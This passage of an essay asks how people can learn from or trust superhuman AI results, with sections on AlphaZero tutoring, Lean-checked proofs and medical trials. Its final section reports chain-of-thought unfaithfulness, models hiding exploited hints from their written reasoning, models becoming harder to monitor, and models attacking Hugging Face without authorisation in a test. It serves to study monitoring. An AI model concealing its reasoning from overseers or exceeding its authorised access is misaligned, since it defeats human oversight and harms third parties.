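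A better test would use pairs of nearly identical positions. AlphaZero's plan would work in one position but fail in the other because of a small change, such as a pawn on a different square. A player who had only learned to prefer odd moves would choose the odd move in both, while one who understood the plan would know that the change makes it fail.

### Michie's standard

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a way to judge this kind of teaching. He called machine learning "weak" if a program predicts better with more data, and "strong" if the program can also state what it has learned in symbols. It is "ultra-strong" if the program can also teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data.

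The last clause requires a comparison that the grandmaster study lacks. The players improved, but nobody knows whether they improved more than they would have by studying the puzzles for the same amount of time without AlphaZero's lines.

Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues tested Michie's standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) using inductive logic programming, in which a program learns human-readable rules from examples. King describes how scientists used this approach in the early 1990s to relate the structure of possible drugs to their activity. Muggleton's participants could not work out the rule in a made-up chemistry problem from examples, but after reading the rule the program had learned, they could apply it correctly to new cases. So people can sometimes learn and use a rule that they could not discover themselves.

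A learned rule may include an intermediate idea that the program has invented, such as "parent" in a rule about grandparents. Another of their experiments showed that people understood rules less well when these ideas had meaningless names. AlphaZero's concepts had no names.

Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Muggleton and other colleagues studied people learning a simple two-player game. Those who received a suitable rule from a program did better than people who learned by themselves, but they did worse when the rule was too complicated or took more mental work to apply than it saved. A true statement of what a model knows can therefore leave people worse off, and researchers can detect this only by comparing them with unaided learners.

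These rules were much simpler than AlphaZero's ideas, and the researchers could write them down exactly. The experiments show that a program can meet Michie's standard, but they don't show whether a superhuman program can.

### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. Language models could do more because they can answer in words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model as a teacher.

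In agentic interpretability, the model proactively helps a person understand it over a long conversation. It tracks what she knows and where she is confused, and adapts its explanations to her, while she builds a picture of how the model works. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as attribution graphs, which people use to examine a model without its help.

They imagine a language model that plays chess as well as AlphaZero and tries to teach a player a new idea called "super_chess_37". It might find out that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It would then design puzzles just beyond her ability, answer her questions and gradually introduce the idea.

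The plan includes naming the idea. In related work on neologisms, Hewitt, Kim and colleagues added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word, using examples of what it should mean. The model could then describe the word in ordinary language. To test a description, the researchers replaced the word with it and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They sometimes found "machine-only synonyms", which look unrelated to a person but have the same effect on the model. A person would therefore still have to test whether a description that works for the model also works for her.

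A good tutor could also make ordinary expert writing easier to follow. Malone's *AI's black box problem* quotes the mathematical physicist Nichol Furey, who says that AI systems write for their audience and human authors often don't.

A fluent tutor may leave a student feeling that she understands when she does not. Kim and colleagues want to judge the teaching by what the student has learned, so the tutor should be absent when she tries new cases. They also suggest using language models in place of students when an experiment with people would be too slow or expensive. This substitution has the same weakness as the filter in the AlphaZero study, because a lesson that works on a network may not work on a person.

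Conversations are hard to study scientifically. Each student asks different questions, and the model may answer the same question differently on another day. The student's replies are part of the method, so researchers can't hold them fixed while improving the rest of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which would at least give other people something to check.

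They also accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could withhold information, so they expect inspective methods to suit safety work better. One possible check is to change parts of the model while it is talking. They compare this to brain surgery on an awake patient, in which the surgeon asks questions to find out what each area does. A model that lied about what a part does would have to keep its answers consistent with the effects of changing that part.

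A player who masters super_chess_37 may still know nothing about how the model found it or how the model would behave outside chess. Kim and colleagues hope that people will keep up with the models themselves, but better chess scores would be weak evidence that they are doing so.

### Experiments that machines designed

Physicists have already learned ideas from computer-generated designs that they did not understand at first. In 2016, Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna presented Melvin, a program they had written. It combined the parts of an optical laboratory, such as crystals and mirrors, and calculated what each arrangement would do. They had been looking for a way to produce a complicated kind of entanglement, in which several particles share a single quantum state. Melvin found one, and Krenn then had to work out why it succeeded.

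He extracted an idea about crystals that occasionally turn one photon into a pair. If two crystals send their photons along exactly the same paths, nobody can tell which crystal produced a pair, and this uncertainty can create entanglement. Physicists had known of a similar effect since an experiment in 1991, but they had not used it in this way. Krenn and his colleagues called the method "entanglement by path identity".

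They then found that they could draw such experiments as graphs. Each dot is a detector, and each line is a crystal that sends one photon to each of the two dots it joins. An experiment might have four detectors, A, B, C and D, joined by crystals AB, CD, AC and BD. If each detector registers one photon, then either AB and CD each produced a pair, or AC and BD did. In quantum mechanics, these two possibilities combine. If AB and CD make photons of type 0, and AC and BD make photons of type 1, the result is an entangled state in which the four photons are all 0 or all 1.

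Anyone who understands this can answer new questions without the program. For example, if crystal CD breaks, the first possibility disappears, and so does the entanglement. Adding crystals AD and BC creates a third possibility. A fourth that uses new crystals is impossible because A has only three possible partners. These physicists therefore passed the whole test of understanding for something a machine had found.

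A later program simplified its designs by removing every unnecessary connection, which made the idea behind them easier to see. Krenn has since worked on a much larger problem with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), they used a program to design instruments that measure tiny distortions of space. By their calculations, the best designs could let astronomers observe up to 50 times as much of the universe. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues needed months to understand one early design, which sent light around an extra ring three kilometres long. The design seemed to use a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

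Krenn considers it unacceptable for physics to end up with solutions that physicists cannot understand, but he thinks they could break such solutions into manageable pieces. His own work supports this view, though in favourable conditions. The designs consist of parts that physicists already know, such as mirrors and crystals, and they can remove any part and calculate what happens. The ring was also an old human idea in an unexpected place. A model that predicts how proteins fold has no such familiar parts, so someone would have to find its pieces first. We can also learn little from the published successes about how many machine-made designs physicists have tried and failed to explain.

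Some physicists mind this less than Krenn does. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that being able to reproduce a result matters more than being able to interpret the model that produced it.

### What could replace a chess puzzle

Kim concedes that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. AlphaZero can supply thousands of positions that illustrate the same idea, each with an answer from a far stronger player. A grandmaster can try a dozen in two hours. In science, a new case may take years of laboratory work, and at the frontier nobody has the answers. Particle physicists, for instance, now use programs that learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag unusual ones. Malone reports that one such search, at the Large Hadron Collider in 2024, found no significant sign of new physics. If a program did find a strange group of collisions,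 physicists would have to explain them before anyone could set puzzles about them with known answers.

Krenn and colleagues suggested a different kind of test in *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A person or a machine teaches a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has passed on its understanding. This test does not require puzzles, but a confident explanation can mislead the referee, particularly in a field where the referee does not know the answers.

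Protein science may offer test problems that are closer to puzzles. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked entrants to predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Researchers could use such unpublished measurements to test people. They would divide biologists at random into three groups. One group would learn from a model's explanations, another would see the same examples and predictions without explanations, and the third would spend the same time with ordinary teaching materials. Everyone would then predict new cases without the model, and the researchers would check the answers against the experimenters' measurements.

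Some questions should ask what happens when one building block of a protein changes. AlphaFold was not designed to predict the effects of such small changes, so the answers would have to come from laboratory experiments. If the first group did better than the others on these questions, and still did so several months later, the model would have met Michie's standard on a scientific problem. If the group did better only on proteins like those in the lessons, the biologists would probably have learned to imitate the model.

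## The view that checked results need not be understood

People can also use what a model finds without understanding it. A mathematician can have a computer check every step of a model's proof. If the check is reliable, she can use the theorem in her own work even if she never finds out why it is true. On this view, understanding a result is one way to become confident in it, but other ways are often better.

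Mathematicians have good reason to doubt their own reading of long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that nobody can stack equal balls more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the computer calculations it relied on. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the whole proof so that a computer could check it, which took them until 2014.

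### How Lean checks a proof

Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking that software worked as intended. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

In Lean, every object has a type, and a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. The kernel works out a proof's type and compares it with the claimed statement.

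Take the statement 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, written S, so 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The kernel applies the second rule twice and then the first, which turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)). 4 also stands for S(S(2)), so the two sides are the same and the kernel accepts the proof.

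Reasoning from one statement to another works by matching types. A proof that A implies B is a function f that turns any proof a of A into a proof f(a) of B. The kernel accepts f(a) only if a proves exactly A. Long proofs contain enormous numbers of these steps, each as simple as this one.

Lean also accepts three standard axioms without proof. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, and another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as a single object. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick a member of any nonempty collection. An author can add more axioms or use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so checking a theorem carefully includes listing everything it depends on.

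The check does not depend on who wrote the proof. Even if a model found the proof by trial and error, or for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the kernel will reject it if one step fails. The model's record plays no part in the check, so a person who accepts the result needs to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for an expert to read.

The kernel could contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written separate versions in several languages. Suppose each version had one chance in 1,000 of accepting a particular false proof. If their mistakes were unrelated, two versions would both accept it one time in a million. But programmers who work from the same description of Lean's rules could all copy a flaw in it. If a tenth of that risk came from the description, both versions would accept the false proof about one time in 10,000, and adding more versions would hardly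 lower that rate.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for some complex numbers s and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the primes stay close to their expected distribution.

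Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page statement on his website. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's method relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote, he added that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them "might make zero sense", so even he was relying on the check.

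He published the Lean code without a paper. He had described a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said that this was a joke (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). He also admitted in a post, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (Business Standard, *Riemann puzzle*).

On 21 November, Lean's users and developers published a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, endorsed it. They had "full confidence" that the proof was correct, and they gave four reasons:

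- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and they had all obtained the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools found that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the raw proof, in a form that kept any malicious code in the original files from interfering.

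Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also address the risk of a shared flaw. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. Rubinstein ran his own checks and reported the same day that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them and found no errors.

Checking a proof this way is much faster than reading it. Within a day, mathematicians had confirmed the proof Alpöge announced, though nobody could read it. Hours after his announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a shorter, 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI in ordinary mathematical language. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An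 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

For some purposes, knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is enough. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Mathematicians can now delete the "if" without reading Alpöge's code. One such result concerns a quick test for whether a number n is prime, which tries the whole numbers up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 trials for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians previously had to assume the generalised hypothesis to guarantee the answer, but Alpöge's code also proves that hypothesis for the functions involved. A programmer can rely on the test without knowing any number theory.

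Mathematical institutions have moved more slowly than the checkers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of its Millennium Prize Problems, and its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter version of the proof on 25 November and stressed that no mathematician had read all of it, ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports. Around the end of the month, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* found no documented error that would refute the proof, and no complete human review of the long explanations that people had begun to write with AI.

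### Whether the statement says what people meant

A kernel can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to contradict it. A hidden contradiction in the conditions of a complicated theorem can make it empty in the same way. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement, however reliable the kernel is.

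For the Riemann Hypothesis, this is fairly easy. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the formal statement well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. They also used the same body of definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, which would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the definitions.

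New or less precise problems are harder. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a piece of mathematics. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee later released the Lean code. Woit (2026) argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves much less than the prize problem requires.

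Woit's objection is about the kind of existence the code establishes. Any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 must cluster around some point, and a mathematician can prove this while knowing nothing else about the point. A "compactness" argument does something similar for a series of approximations to a physical theory. The official description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs of this kind unless they also establish further properties of the limit. He says OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind it excludes. If he is right, the main question would still be open even if every step in the code were valid. Checking the code with more kernels would not settle the dispute, because the disagreement is about what a solution to the problem was meant to show.

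A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who read the paper to learn why the checked result was true would have studied an argument that Lean had not checked.

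### Why the result is true

Mathematicians had this debate nearly fifty years ago, about the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that a smaller map would need five colours too. The original map could not then have been the smallest, so no such map exists. Nobody could do all the calculations by hand.

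The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this proof changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. To accept this one, mathematicians had to trust that a computer had run properly, which is a fact about the physical world. Tymoczko imagined Martians who accept a theorem whenever their greatest mathematician vouches for it. He thought appealing to a computer had the same logical form, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

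Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs also depend on facts about the world. Someone who reads a long proof trusts her memory of earlier pages and her ability to calculate without slips. This seems right, and it makes surveyability a matter of degree. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean. His proof removed most of the remaining doubt about the original programs, but it did not provide a short reason why four colours are enough.

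In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy came less from doubt than from a desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He wanted mathematicians to judge their work by how much it advanced people's understanding of mathematics. His example was the derivative, which a student can think of as the slope of a curve, a speed, or the best straight-line approximation near a point. A formal definition covers all of these, but each suggests different questions and uses.

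In the 1970s, Thurston damaged the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, by proving too many theorems too quickly. Within a few years, most other mathematicians had left the subject, partly because they heard that he was solving its remaining problems. His results were correct, but he had done too little to pass on the ways of thinking behind them. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping other people think about them, and the field grew.

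People have made some progress in understanding why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The first step shows that, for arbitrarily large Y, a certain combination of sums over primes stays below x^(1/2+9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small as one likes.

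The next step rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums swing by an amount that grows like x^0.6. If the ceiling were x^0.55, then at x = 10^40 the swing would be about a hundred times the ceiling, ignoring constant factors. The last step uses symmetry to rule out zeros with real part below 1/2. The remaining zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2, so a zero with real part below 1/2 would have a partner with real part above 1/2, which the previous step ruled out.

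Specialists already understood the second and third steps, but the difficulty is in the ceiling. Root.cz, summarising an outline by Rubinstein in 15 steps, says that a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be either 0 or at least 1,000 in size. Most of the work is in getting from this idea to the ceiling. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis, but it does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds that the ceiling needs. So specialists could name the proof's main parts and say how they fit together, but they could not yet explain the most important one, the ceiling.

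Checking can help with this work, because anyone who rewrites a proof like this can make bold changes and rely on the kernel to catch mistakes. An outside project tried to shorten the original code by deleting everything that the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified parts of it, replaced others with new arguments, and condensed it again. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, had already said on 20 November that he believed "there will be simpler ways to do it", as Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports.

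Mathematicians also hope to learn from a proof what to try next. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that people prize problems like this one partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Someone who knows only that the theorem is true learns neither. On 29 November, however, Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its formal proof assumed three outside results as axioms. An independent check the next day confirmed that the proof used only those three, but someone still had to verify that they matched the published theorems. If the extension holds, a proof can lead to new results before people have properly understood it. The question would then be whether people can see what to try next, or only AI systems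 can.

### Hundreds of results at once

A single famous theorem attracts many people willing to explain it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 719 manuscripts. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) describes them as covering 372 families of results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 research problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs, so mathematicians could not rely on proof-checking software for the rest. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 719 would take about 28 years of expert time.

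The company's results include a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. A specialist told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. How much that matters depends on whether the proof can be reliably checked. Mathematicians could use such a theorem while they tried to understand it if they had a formal proof and had carefully vetted the formal statement. If there were no formal proof and nobody understood the argument, they could judge the theorem only by the model's track record.

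At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job. Yates expects producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. People would then have to decide which checked theorems deserve attention, and a kernel can't help with that because it accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones.

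### Where there is no proof checker

In medicine, policy and most of science, no set of rules can settle whether a finding is true. A randomised trial is the closest thing medicine has to a proof-checking kernel. Suppose a new drug reduces the share of patients who die from 10% to 7%. A trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, and it could take years. Even then, the result would be an average for patients like those in the trial. Unlike a proof about all prime numbers, which covers even the ones nobody has looked at, a trial in adults does not show that the drug is safe for children.

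Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay from March 2026, gives another reason why science needs understanding. AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not match human ones, or in forms meant for other AI systems. But a discovery has to pass through human laboratories, hospitals and regulators before it is useful, so the essay concludes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Such discoveries could go unused in a mass of output that no institution can work through. Chess players can follow an engine's strange advice because the rules never change, whereas a scientific discovery may change the concepts that scientists use.

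Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin since the 1950s, though scientists still do not fully know how it works. The essay raises this counterexample and replies that metformin came from a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine to animal studies and clinical trials, and that AI-generated science may not follow such a path.

Anyone who gives that reply concedes that people did not need to know what metformin did inside cells. They needed to know what to give, to whom and how to tell whether it was working. Doctors could measure blood sugar. They also knew that the kidneys remove metformin from the body, so they could avoid giving it to patients with failing kidneys. In a large British trial reported in 1998, overweight patients with type 2 diabetes who were assigned to metformin were 36% less likely to die during the study than those treated mainly with diet.

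An AI system's discovery could be used in the same way. If a model proposed a new molecule and a dose, doctors could test it without understanding the model's reasons. They could even test a rule based on a machine-unique concept. For example, a hospital could let the model decide who receives a treatment in one group of patients, use the usual method in another, and compare how many survived in each. As with a theorem in Lean, people would have to understand the claim but not the reasons for it. The essay's conclusion is therefore too strong, unless "interpreted" means only that people can tell what to do and what would count as success.

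But it is hard to predict what will happen in new circumstances without knowing the mechanism. In the same British study, some patients already taking another common diabetes drug had metformin added, and they died of diabetes-related causes more often than those who stayed on the other drug alone. The group was small, and the result may have been due to chance. Someone who knew how the two drugs acted could have judged better whether the combination was likely to be dangerous, but doctors lacked that knowledge and had to wait for more patients' results.

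People may also refuse to act on a finding that they cannot explain, even when it works. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined patients. About 11% of the mothers there died in 1846, and about 1% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his advice, partly because he could not convincingly explain why it worked, and most accepted it only decades later, once they had the germ theory of disease.

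Policy offers even fewer opportunities for testing. A central bank that followed a model's advice on interest rates could not rerun the same year with a different rate, so it could only build up a track record. If a system has been right n times in a row on independent, similar cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. After 200 successes, the limit is 1.5%. A bank that sets rates eight times a year would need 25 years to reach 200, and it would probably have replaced the model many times by then. To rule out a disaster rate of one in 10,000 decisions, it would need about 30,000 successes.

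Trials are also too expensive to run on everything a model proposes. A kernel can check a long proof in hours, so mathematicians can check first and decide later what to study. A medical researcher with 1,000 suggested drugs and money for ten trials has to choose which drugs to test before she has any results. She could choose by mechanism if she understood why each drug was supposed to work. Otherwise she could let the model rank the drugs, but she would also need to test some of the low-ranked ones to find out whether the ranking was any good.

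## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A researcher with 1,000 suggested drugs could also choose among them by reading what the model wrote while it worked on each one. The strongest language models now write a chain of thought before they answer, in steps and mostly in ordinary words. If the chain of thought accurately records how the model reached its answer, she can follow the reasoning no matter how many quantities the network combined to produce each sentence.

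Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) claims that the chain of thought models write "was never really their own reasoning", only text they produce after or alongside the real computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that on hard tasks, models have to do some of their reasoning in the text.

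Even an accurate record of a model's reasoning would be incomplete. If the model writes that a molecule should bind tightly to a receptor, the researcher learns that the conclusion depends on this judgement, but the text may not explain how the network produced it.

### Why a hard task may need the text

A language model calculates each word fragment in one pass from its first layer to its last, adds the fragment to the text, and starts again at the first layer. A reasoning model writes a long text this way before it answers. Its training rewards right answers, and developers usually do not grade the text that comes before them.

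During one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention can retrieve what the network computed at a previous word, but only for use in a later layer. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the fragment of text the model has just written.

Suppose a task needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and one layer can do one step. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers needs at least 11 passes, so at least ten fragments of text have to carry results from one pass to the next. Each fragment is one of about 50,000 possibilities, so it holds less than 16 bits of information. A single list of activations in GPT-3 takes up more than 12,000 times as much space.

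Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. They think people can understand this text by default, because models learn to use words from human writing. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, and that tendency could disappear. Even on hard tasks, some of the relevant reasoning may not appear in the text.

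### Readable, faithful and complete

Suppose a bank's model recommends a loan and writes, "Her income covers the repayments three times over, so approve." Anyone can read that explanation, but it reflects the cause of the recommendation only if the model would have rejected her application if her income had been much lower. The explanation is incomplete if the model would also have rejected her application if she had lived on a different street.

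Researchers usually call the first property legibility and the second faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the third coverage, and uses a language model to score texts for legibility and coverage. This is easy to do, but the text alone, however fluent, gives no direct evidence of what caused the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness with a diagram. P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the text:

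P → C → A

A model's written reasoning is unfaithful when the model gets from the prompt to its answer without relying on that reasoning. Researchers can test for this by editing the reasoning. If a model writes "17 × 24 = 408", they can change 408 to 418 and let it continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model was using that line. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake, so a negative result is harder to interpret.

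Experiments of this kind have found that models vary widely in how much they use their text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that one group found the text mattered more on problems that needed more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Korbak and colleagues would expect this result, and it shows that the claim that the text was never the model's reasoning is too sweeping. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reader could mistake the later steps for reasons when they had no effect on the answer.

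### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that could change a model's answer, then check whether its chain of thought mentions it. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

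In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, its written reasoning referred to the hints only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning referred to them in fewer than 2% of cases.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a similar test of 12 reasoning models with public weights, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that consisted of added text changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and was not clearly higher for larger models.

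The rise from 25% to 70% is weak evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% on his version of the test, almost twice its score on Anthropic's.

The measured rate depends on the judge's standard too. Young also used a method that accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. On hints about a professor's opinion, this method gave a rate of 97%, while the main judge, which checked whether the text depended on the hint, gave 54%. Many of the texts probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as if the model had worked it out independently.

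Models acknowledged some influences more often than others. The rate was 79% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 36% for hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

Chance may account for some of the 36% figure, since Young asked each question only once without a hint. The earlier-conversation hint apparently changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%. If 3% of runs would have switched to the hinted option anyway, more than a quarter of those changes had nothing to do with the hint, and faithful reasoning would not have mentioned it in those runs.

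Hints are also an unusual influence on a model's answer, because the model can copy the hinted answer without reasoning. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. In the paper's own experiments, the written reasoning sometimes gave a wrong cause for the model's choice. At other times it left out an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted from reading it what the model did.

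A reader who sees only the final reply has even less information about how the model reached its answer. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in 88% of their chains of thought but in only 29% of their final replies.

### A fragile opportunity

An incomplete record of a model's reasoning is good enough for some purposes. Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, recommended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. A monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases, and models have sometimes written their intentions plainly, for example "Let's hack".

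Investigators have also used chains of thought to reconstruct incidents. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*).

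Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because it depended on how companies trained their models at the time. They asked developers to measure how well monitors could read this reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

OpenAI published such results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ordinary tests, one of the models did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done. The score was in effect the share of real cases the monitor caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. A monitor that caught 80% of the real cases and cleared 90% of the others would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

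A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra across most text lengths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mainly to shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but in a few tests it remained even in long texts. For example, experimenters changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent reason for them.

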